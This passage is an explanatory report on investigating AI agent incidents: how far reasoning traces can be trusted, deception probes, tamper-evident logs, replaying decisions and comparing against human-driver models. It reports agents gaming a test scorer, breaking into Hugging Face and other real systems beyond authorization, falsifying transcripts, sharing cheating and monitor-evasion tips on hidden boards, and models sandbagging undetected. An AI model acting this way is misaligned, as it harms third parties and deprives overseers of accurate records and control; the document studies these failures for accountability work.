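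When a clue was too hard to use without written reasoning, the models almost always showed that reasoning. METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which a model plausibly hid it. But METR counted a trace as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed all the main steps in working it out. A trace could therefore pass by showing the right multiplication, even if it gave a false source for the numbers. The models did not reliably meet a stricter standard, which required the trace to say that the model had used the clue, even when the clues were complex. An agent's trace could similarly show correctly how it calculated a refund but misstate where it got the price. An investigator can check the model input to find where the price came from.

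METR also gave another model the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs in which the first model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others. At those rates, a search for something rare would produce many false alarms. If a firm ran such a detector on 10,000 traces, 100 of them affected by a hidden influence, it would find about 99 of those and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flagged trace in five would be a real case.

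A 2026 replication on more models, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, supports the distinction between simple and complex hints. Concealed use of simple hints exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With complex hints, the excess nearly disappeared. There are apparently exceptions, judging by the title of another 2026 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

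Newer models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that its GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI notes that this evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

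An investigator should therefore give the trace more weight when the task was harder. A model that spends two days planning a software migration has to write most of its plan down, but deciding whether to pay one ordinary-looking invoice may take so little calculation that the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning.

### What traces revealed in a real incident

In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning.

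The traces suggested that, among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 60 percent primarily wanted to understand the test's automated scorer so that they could fool it, and roughly 30 percent wanted solutions or records of other attempts. From the agents' commands alone, an investigator might have concluded that they wanted to steal the test's answers. The traces also showed that agents knew the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Even agents that wanted to falsify the record of their actions didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning.

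This is strong evidence that traces can reveal intent, particularly in long and complicated work. The percentages are less reliable, because most transcripts were so long that the investigators had another OpenAI model classify the motives, and they didn't have time to check its work in detail. METR found that this model's output often reflected the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its output didn't make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was plainly malicious. A firm that has an AI model summarise its agent's traces for a court should expect the same bias and have a person read the decisive passages in full.

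### Raw reasoning and summaries

OpenAI gave these investigators access to the raw text on its premises but let them publish no more than thirty excerpts of it, so they paraphrased others. Ordinary business customers usually get less, because recent commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return only a summary of their reasoning. Davies and Bearman give two legitimate reasons for keeping the raw text private. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

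A summary is weaker evidence than the raw text because it adds a second possible source of error. If the summary of the Northgate trace doesn't mention fraud, the wholesaler can't tell whether the model never considered it or the summary left it out. Rates of admission measured on raw text also don't apply to a summary.

Raw text has its own drawback, since it can drift away from ordinary English. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published excerpts from another incident, it added what it called "plain-language interpretations". A court may therefore need both a plain-language version to read and the raw text, so that the other side's expert can check one against the other.

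A deployer who may have to produce evidence should label each recorded trace as raw or summarised and save the provider's identifier for the request, so that the provider can find the original. The contract should require the provider to preserve the raw text once it learns of an incident and to release it to an independent examiner. Without such a clause, a customer may be unable to get the raw text examined. Davies and Bearman recommend access for qualified outsiders such as embedded evaluators, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers, but an expert hired for a dispute over an £18,400 invoice doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't depend on a provider for the raw text, which is a reason to use one where disputes are likely.

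### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability methods examine the numbers a model computes internally instead of the text it writes. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise patterns in those numbers, such as those that distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) tested linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The test cases included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming. When the threshold was set so that the probe wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered this promising but not good enough for a robust defence against deception. The error rates apply to that model and those test cases,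 so an expert who wanted to use a probe on a payment agent would first have to measure the probe's errors on that agent's model doing similar work.

In the invoice case, a probe might indicate whether the model internally treated "no warnings" as false when it wrote those words. It couldn't establish why the model paid, but it could give investigators a reason to doubt a trace that otherwise looks convincing, or to look again at one that seems suspicious.

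Saving all this internal activity as the agent works would be impractical. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, one 50,000-character input would generate about 16 GB. Saving only the input, output and model version takes far less storage, and the activity can be recomputed from them if a dispute arises. For a proprietary model, only the provider can do this or allow it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure programmes, on their premises or through special interfaces, to give investigators this access after severe incidents.

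### How much weight to give a trace

There is little real disagreement about whether to keep traces. Researchers who find them informative and those who distrust them would both want to have one after an incident. They disagree about how far to believe it. METR regards the text as good enough to catch much of the behaviour that matters, while Levy and colleagues want readers to treat it as an artefact to investigate. The evidence supports different answers for different kinds of statement:

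| What the trace contains | What it supports | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to break a rule, followed by the act | Good evidence that the agent registered the rule and acted anyway | Compare the plan with the recorded tool calls |
| A mistaken belief about the task | A strong lead to one of the four types of cognitive error | Compare the belief with the model input |
| A harmless reason for a harmful act | Weak evidence, since the model may have written it to fit a choice already made | Replay the step with that reason removed |
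| No mention of some influence | Very weak evidence that the influence was absent | Replay the step without the influence |

Frank statements deserve more weight than silence or excuses, but courts and regulators should be careful how they use them. If companies regularly lose cases because of frank statements in their agents' traces, they will have a reason to train agents not to make them. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning can teach a model to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour. A regulator could reduce that incentive by basing penalties on what the agent did and how the company supervised it, and using the trace mainly to find the cause.

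## Protecting the record from loss and alteration

Even a complete and accurate trace is weak evidence if someone could have changed it afterwards. If the contractor that built the wholesaler's scaffold also runs the recorder, it holds the evidence that its own 4,000-character limit kept the fraud warning from the model. One of its employees could change "4,000" to "9,000" in a few seconds.

An agent's operator may also delete logs to save space or to hide poor supervision. A developer may hold the only copy, as Uber did with its software's classifications in the Tempe crash. An intruder will usually try to remove signs of the break-in. The agent itself can damage the record if its tools let it edit files, by accident or because a false record would help it pass a test.

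Records fail in several ways, most of which need no bad intent:

- Overwriting erases old entries to make room for new ones, as happened to the Air Canada cockpit audio.
- Truncation cuts off the end of a record or of a single entry.
- A gap is a missing stretch in the middle, for instance because a restart wiped an agent's recent history.
- Wrong or missing times can make it impossible to tell which of two events came first.
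- Selective export leaves the full record intact but gives investigators only part of it.

Apart from overwriting, investigators ran into all of these problems when they studied the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents taking its hacking test, ExploitGym, from the internet and from one another. But about 1,200 of them found a message board that agents had improvised inside an internal service for software packages, and used it to share ways of cheating. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Some agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

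OpenAI already had records that suggested a problem. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI didn't discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its independent investigation.

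### Keeping the record out of reach

A recorder should run where the agent has no permission to write. For the wholesaler, this could be a separate server that copies each model input on its way to the provider. In the July incident, agents edited logs in their own working environments, but the transcripts METR received came from a different logging system and were unaffected.

Separation protects a record less if an agent can gain administrator permissions. By 19 July, agents had these permissions on a group of machines that ran the service containing the message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered them, but couldn't rule it out. Copying messages to a separate system as they were posted would have largely removed that doubt.

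The recorder should then write to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions until a set date. If the contractor's own administrator can lift that restriction, the storage prevents accidental changes, but the contractor can still alter the record deliberately. A different company should therefore control the restriction, or at least hold a second copy. A second copy also protects against fire and hardware failure.

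### A hash chain in three entries

Append-only storage still requires outsiders to trust whoever runs it. A hash chain lets them check for themselves whether anyone has changed an entry.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and with a good method even a one-character change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on everything that came before it.

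For example, in a toy version of the invoice record, each hash is the remainder after adding the previous hash to the number in the entry and dividing by 97. The first entry has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from zero.

| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 4,000 to 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Directory returned 9,000 characters | 0 + 9,000 | 76 | 76 |
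| 2. Model received 4,000 characters | 76 + 4,000 | 2 | 55 |
| 3. Agent paid £18,400 | 2 + 18,400 | 69 | 25 |

Suppose the contractor changes the second entry to 9,000, so that the model appears to have received the whole page. An examiner who repeats the calculation gets 55 for that entry, but the stored hash is 2. The contractor could replace the 2 with 55, but the third entry's hash should then be 25, and the stored one is 69. To hide the change, the contractor would have to replace every later hash as well.

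The toy rule is easy to cheat, since changing 4,000 to 4,097 leaves the hash at 2. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cover the whole entry and are designed to make it infeasible to find a second text with the same hash.

A chain can also be compatible with a duty to delete personal data. The recorder can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and calculate the hashes from the encrypted text. Destroying a customer's key makes that customer's text unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

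### Outside time stamps and accurate clocks

Someone who controls the whole chain can still recalculate all of it quickly with a computer, so the wholesaler needs to give the latest hash, 69, to someone the contractor doesn't control. An independent time-stamping service can add the date and time to the hash, sign the result and return it. If the hash at that point in the chain is later 25, anyone with the signed stamp can see that something has changed. The service receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the wholesaler's suppliers.

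Stamps also reveal deletions from the end of the record. If the contractor deletes the third entry, the remaining two still form a valid chain ending in 2, but the signed 69 shows that the chain was once longer. With hourly stamps, someone has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed, so the recorder could request an extra stamp before and after each payment.

A time stamp shows that an entry existed by a certain time, not when the event in it took place. Establishing when the event happened requires an accurate clock on every system involved. Suppose a colleague had added the fraud warning on the day of the payment. The directory logs the warning at 14:03 and the payment system logs the payment at 14:02, so the warning seems to have come too late. But if the directory's clock was three minutes fast, the warning was added two minutes before the agent paid. Each system should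 regularly check its clock against a common reference and log any correction. The recorder should also number its entries, so that their order is clear even if a clock is wrong.

In the July incident, the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times within its limits on time and computing. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the actions in between evenly to estimate their times.

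METR tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test probably understates the method's errors, because known times tend to cluster together, and METR expects errors of hours in some places where they are sparse. The estimates are accurate enough for a day-by-day history, but when hundreds of agents are reading each other's messages, an error of even 12 seconds can reverse the apparent order of a message and the action it supposedly caused. Recording the time of each action would have made estimation unnecessary and taken only a few bytes per action.

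### Matching records that others hold

A contractor can alter its own log but not the bank's. In the invoice case, an examiner could compare the trace with the bank's record of the payment, the email provider's copy of the invoice and the model provider's log of the request. If all four are consistent, several organisations would have had to make matching changes to produce a false account.

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records and established that they were investigating the same attack. When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, the company didn't know which model was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the same outside account and the name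 of an OpenAI server.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face recovered logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they used as a base, then matched the actions against its own platform logs. The company did not need OpenAI's transcripts for this reconstruction, so investigators have a separate account to compare them with.

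Outside records can also reveal incidents that a company hasn't disclosed. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used programming site. The agents had been sharing tips there on cheating and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

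### Handing the record over

Investigators also need to know what happened to the evidence between the incident and their examination, a history called the chain of custody. Whoever collects a record should make an exact copy, calculate its hash, and note who received it and when. Examiners can then work on the copy, as the hacker did with the Tesla data, and anyone can later recalculate the hash to check that they worked on the right file.

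Where possible, responders should copy the evidence on a compromised machine before cleaning it. After the July attack, OpenAI's responders wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected systems. This is sensible security practice, but wiping a machine destroys any evidence on it that hasn't been copied.

The custody notes should also state how the material was selected. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 messages about the attack from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three of those agents. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

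OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent in the set. It concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps where a restart had wiped recent history, and others ended too early. One message appeared on the board two hours after its apparent author's transcript stopped. METR could detect these losses only because the board and the transcripts were separate records. The wholesaler could run the same check by picking 100 payments from its bank statements and looking for each one in the agent's traces.

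### A perfect copy of a false entry

A hash chain with outside stamps can show that nobody has changed the entries since they were stamped, but not that the entries were true when written or that the recorder captured everything that happened. If the contractor's scaffold had wrongly reported that the model received all 9,000 characters, the chain would have preserved that error. If the recorder had been off for ten minutes, the chain would have joined the entries on either side of the gap. A recorder can make such an outage visible by writing an entry every few seconds, even when the agent is idle.

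METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These findings are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI is referring to different logs from the ones METR read. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to verify it. According to both reports, the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers.

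Given this finding, a court should be cautious about relying on an agent's transcript alone, even one with an unbroken chain. For an important action, a matching entry in a system the agent couldn't control, such as the bank's ledger, is stronger evidence.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the independent investigation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, instead of the planned two days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the board.

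The investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The main model the investigators used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data in a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR didn't notice any deliberate lies but wasn't confident it would have caught them.

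Hugging Face also needed AI to read its log of more than 17,000 events, and says it finished in hours instead of days. Commercial models had blocked its requests because the log contained real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. Ideally, the model should come from a different developer than the agent under investigation, since related models may miss the same things.

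Critics objected mainly to the limits OpenAI set. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report, except the general scope and terms of the work.

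Nolan reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared this to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR rely on the companies they investigate to grant future access. METR says it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

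METR's account of its access is more favourable. METR says OpenAI provided more data on request, let the investigators question nine researchers in some depth and attested that the transcripts were unredacted. It also says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report points out. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, though The Decoder reported that METR had earlier said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

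Wildeford's comparison overstates how much evidence was lost, since most of the evidence for the week in question survived. His point about time is stronger. METR learned of the falsified transcripts only on its third visit, which wasn't part of the original plan, so a two-day investigation would have missed them.

Outsiders have even less to check. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face's account is a few pages shorter but includes specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. If OpenAI had deposited its logs with an independent custodian as the agents ran, METR could have chosen its own transcripts and dates from the start. Investigators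 could have read the logs without OpenAI's permission, though they would still have needed its staff to explain them.

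## Replaying an incident to test what caused it

Even a complete and untampered record of the Northgate payment can't show whether the agent would still have paid if the fraud warning had reached the model. An investigator can test this by replaying the incident, which means running the same system again on the recorded inputs. The system then makes its decision again, unlike in a log playback, which only displays what the software did at the time.

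Investigators should start by replaying the step with nothing changed. If the agent pays again, the record probably contains whatever led to the payment. If it never pays in many attempts, the record is missing something, perhaps an instruction that the model's provider added after the recorder took its copy. Once a replay reproduces the payment, investigators can change one thing, such as restoring the warning, and see whether the agent still pays.

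### What a replay needs

- **The same model weights.** These are the numbers a model learned in training, and they differ from one version to the next.
- **The same scaffold and configuration.** If someone has since raised the 4,000-character limit, a replay through the current scaffold would test a repaired system.
- **The same settings.** These include the temperature and any random seed, the number that fixes a program's "random" choices. Ezell and colleagues also list the runtime environment, meaning the software and machines that the model ran on.
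- **The recorded tool results.** The replay should use the directory page as it stood on the day. It must also have no connection to the live payment system, or the firm could pay the fraudster twice.

To replay a single decision, the investigator can send the saved model input to the same model and read the next tool call, without running most of the scaffold. Replaying a whole task is harder because, as soon as the agent does something it didn't do originally, the record contains no tool result for that action and someone has to invent one.

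### Why the same input can produce different answers

At most temperature settings, a language model picks its words partly at random, so replays can't be expected to match. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, so replays should match, but in practice they often differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured the effect. The company gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight as "New York City".

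Replaying an incident with the same input can produce different output because of rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which word the model picks, and everything after that word may differ.

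How busy the provider was at 14:02 could therefore have affected whether the wholesaler's agent paid, and the wholesaler's record would not show it.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this work. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, proposes a different method, partly because the rewritten calculations add a fixed overhead even to work that doesn't need repeatable answers.

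The fix is of limited use to an investigator. If the provider switches it on only after an incident, the replays will match each other but may not match the original run. Different hardware or software versions can also change the result. And a perfectly repeatable replay gives only one answer per input, which a stray comma might reverse if the model was almost equally likely to pay or not. An investigator learns more by running the step many times and reporting how often the agent pays.

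### Models that developers have withdrawn

A lawsuit over the payment could take years. The Benavides trial came more than six years after the crash, and commercial models don't last that long. The reference page *Anthropic models* lists Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 as retired, and says Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) includes GPT-5 and o3 among the OpenAI shutdowns.

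A retired model can still exist. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small, low-cost step. Keeping old models running for customers is more expensive, and Anthropic says that cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. It has so far made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no similar promise for other models.

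*Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, relays the objection that Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take the weights over. The more immediate problem for an investigator is that a promise to keep weights doesn't oblige the company to let outsiders run them. A deployer could ask for that access in its contract, and for the software that ran the model to be preserved. A firm that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per weight.

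### Twenty replays of the Northgate payment

Suppose the provider still runs the wholesaler's model. An examiner sends it the saved input 20 times, stopping each run at the first tool call, whether that call makes the payment or does something else, such as querying the invoice. She then repeats the test with the whole directory page in place of the first 4,000 characters. Finally, she repeats it with the whole page minus the warning paragraph, to check whether the extra text alone changes the agent's behavior. The results below are invented. The last column gives a 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the plausible range for the agent's underlying payment rate.

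| Directory page in the model input | Agent pays | Plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 characters, as recorded | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| All 9,000 characters, with the warning | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |
| The whole page without the warning | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% |

The first row shows that the record can reproduce the event. The six runs without a payment aren't evidence against this, because the real payment came from one run of a system that usually pays on this input.

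The second row shows that the warning matters. If it made no difference, chance would divide 15 payments this unevenly only about once in 50,000 tries. The third row makes it unlikely that the page's length caused the difference.

A court would want to know whether the payment that took place depended on the warning being absent. In 100 runs of each version, the agent would pay about 70 times without the warning and about five times with it. At most five of those 70 payments would have gone ahead even with the warning, so at least 65, or 93 percent, depended on its absence, which is well above "more likely than not". However, if the examiner takes the least favourable end of each interval, 48 percent without the warning and 24 percent with it, the figure falls to about half, which is the borderline in a civil case. With 200 replays of each version and the same proportions, the least favourable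 figure would be about 86 percent. A few hundred model calls cost very little compared with an expert's time, so there is no good reason to stop at 20.

The replays don't establish who was at fault. The missing warning can be a cause of the loss even if the 4,000-character limit was reasonable when the developer set it. The replays also don't show what a careful clerk would have done with the shortened page. The agent held back in six of 20 runs without any warning, so it was able to hold back, but a court would still need evidence of how careful people act in that situation to decide whether it should have.

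### Questioning a program with a solver

However many replays the examiner runs, she can't prove that the agent would never pay with the warning in place. An investigator can get that kind of proof for simpler software. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) built soid, a tool that answers questions about a decision program by logical proof.

The investigator starts from the program's log, picks the critical moment and asks one of three kinds of question. A factual question asks what the program did. A "might" question asks whether it would have acted differently in at least one situation within limits the investigator sets. A "would" question asks whether it would have done the same thing in every situation within those limits.

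To answer a question, the tool first traces every route the program could take through its code, treating uncertain inputs as unknowns, and writes those routes as a logical formula. Another program, called a solver, then looks for values of the unknowns that fit the formula. For the question "Would the car always have moved?", it looks for a case in which the car stays put. If no such case exists, the answer is proven to be yes. If the solver finds one, it returns the details, which the investigator can use to frame the next question.

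Judson and colleagues tried this on a simulated crash. A self-driving car without right of way entered a junction because the other car was signalling a turn, but the other car went straight on. They trained three versions of the self-driving car. They penalised the "standard" one heavily for crashes, rewarded the "impatient" one only for speed, and rewarded the "pathological" one mainly for crashing. All three moved off in the same way, so the crash alone couldn't tell them apart. Two further questions did:

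| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it move? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car was signalling? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it have moved wherever the other car was, within a set range? | No | Yes | No |

The standard car had relied on the signal, while the impatient one would have gone regardless. The pathological car ignored the signal but waited or went depending on where the other car was, which fits a driver looking for a collision. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, remarked that even a dog knows the difference between being tripped over and being kicked, and Judson and colleagues want courts to be able to draw the same distinction for programs.

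The method slows down quickly as the range of possible inputs grows. Questions about the signal, which had only three possible values, took about eight seconds to answer. When the other car's position could vary over a continuous range, the number of routes through the code rose from three to 19, and answers took between 139 and 280 seconds. These were small programs in a simple simulated world. The tool also relies on the log being genuine and on the program always giving the same output for the same input, and it doesn't yet support deep neural networks. It is far from being able to handle a language model with tens of billions of weights that reads tens of thousands of characters.

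The scaffold around the model is a better candidate because it is ordinary code. In another test, Judson and colleagues used soid on a health-risk program that took pounds and inches but treated them as kilograms and metres. The part that made the decision was correct, but the code that supplied its inputs was faulty. The wholesaler's scaffold has the same kind of fault. An examiner could ask whether the scaffold would have removed the warning from every page where it started after character 4,000, and get a proof instead of a percentage. She would still need replays to find out what the model does with the remaining text.

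### What replays changed in a real investigation

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July the company had described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew much of that explanation after restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts and editing the evidence they saw.

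At one point in the transcript of a model called Claude Mythos 5, extra signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 percent. The model carried on in about 45 percent of replays with or without the extra signs. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains little of what it did, and Anthropic conceded that it shouldn't have relied on the model's own words. Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan in every replay only when a line of tool output stated explicitly that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of replays.

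Another test shows that the effect of an edit depends on its position. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model didn't stop in any replay. It stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the input, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The examiner in the Northgate case should therefore put the warning back exactly where the agent would have received it. If she put it just before the payment, she would probably exaggerate its effect.

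Replays can also show when a good outcome may have been luck. One of the models, an internal research model, stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. In most replays the same model continued, so the outcome is less reassuring than it looks from the transcript alone, and Anthropic thinks it may have been lucky. A firm investigating a near miss could run the same test to see whether luck prevented the harm.

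### Where replays mislead

The longer replays in Anthropic's study needed tool results that didn't exist, so another Claude model generated them. Anthropic accepts that these can't perfectly match the original environment. Vehicle replays have a similar problem. If an investigator makes the San Francisco robotaxi brake earlier, the recorded traffic behind it won't react and may drive straight through it. The error grows with every second after the change, which is a reason to end a replay as soon as the agent has made the decision in question. Starting late is also a problem, because a model restarted halfway through a transcript that already contains its misconduct may simply continue it.

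An agent may also notice that it is being tested. In Anthropic's full simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models about 30 percent. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody can tell from the simulation how they would behave if they thought the harm was real. In a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) called for deeper study of models' awareness of being tested.

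The Northgate replay is less prone to this problem because the unedited version gives the model exactly the input it had before. The edited version could still look odd, for instance if the examiner forgot to copy the page's formatting. She should search the reasoning traces for any mention of a test, but finding none would prove little.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs a replay, because the party under investigation can pick the starting point, the wording of the edit and the number of runs, and then publish the version it likes best. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Anthropic's replays made the company look worse than its first account had, but outsiders can't count on such candour. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the same incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and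 to transcripts from outside the incident period. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the investigations in depth. In July 2026 METR set out the questions these investigations should answer and the access investigators might need.

Nobody will pay for eight weeks of outside research in an £18,400 dispute. Before any runs start, the two sides could instead agree on the edits, the number of runs and what counts as a payment. The provider would run the model on its own machines, and an examiner both sides accept would supply the inputs and receive every output, including those that help neither side.

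## Comparing an automated vehicle with a human driver

A replay can show what an automated system would have done with different inputs, but not what a human driver would have done in its place. Researchers have built computer models of human drivers, and an investigator can put one into the recorded situation and calculate whether it would have crashed. The result depends heavily on which model the investigator picks and when it takes over the car.

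### Waymo's attentive driver

The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars with a model of a human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation in which two road users will soon collide unless one changes speed or direction. The modelled driver is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* acknowledges that no human drives like that all the time.

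Older models gave the driver a fixed reaction time. One influential set of values allowed 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one and 1.5 for a complete surprise. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that no fixed value works, because reactions depend on how the situation develops. In published experiments where the car ahead braked, average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Differences between the experiments in the time gap to the car ahead explained 88 percent of that variation.

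In NIEON, the clock starts when events begin to contradict what the driver expected. An analyst marks that moment on the recording, then marks a second moment when the surprising evidence is complete. The time between them is the ramp-up time, and the model's reaction time rises with it in a straight line:

reaction time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

When the car ahead brakes abruptly, the ramp-up is short and the model gives a shorter reaction time than when the car slows gradually. Engström and colleagues fitted such a line to real crashes and near-crashes. Analysts mark both moments by hand, following rules for each type of scenario, so two analysts could measure the reaction time from different starting points.

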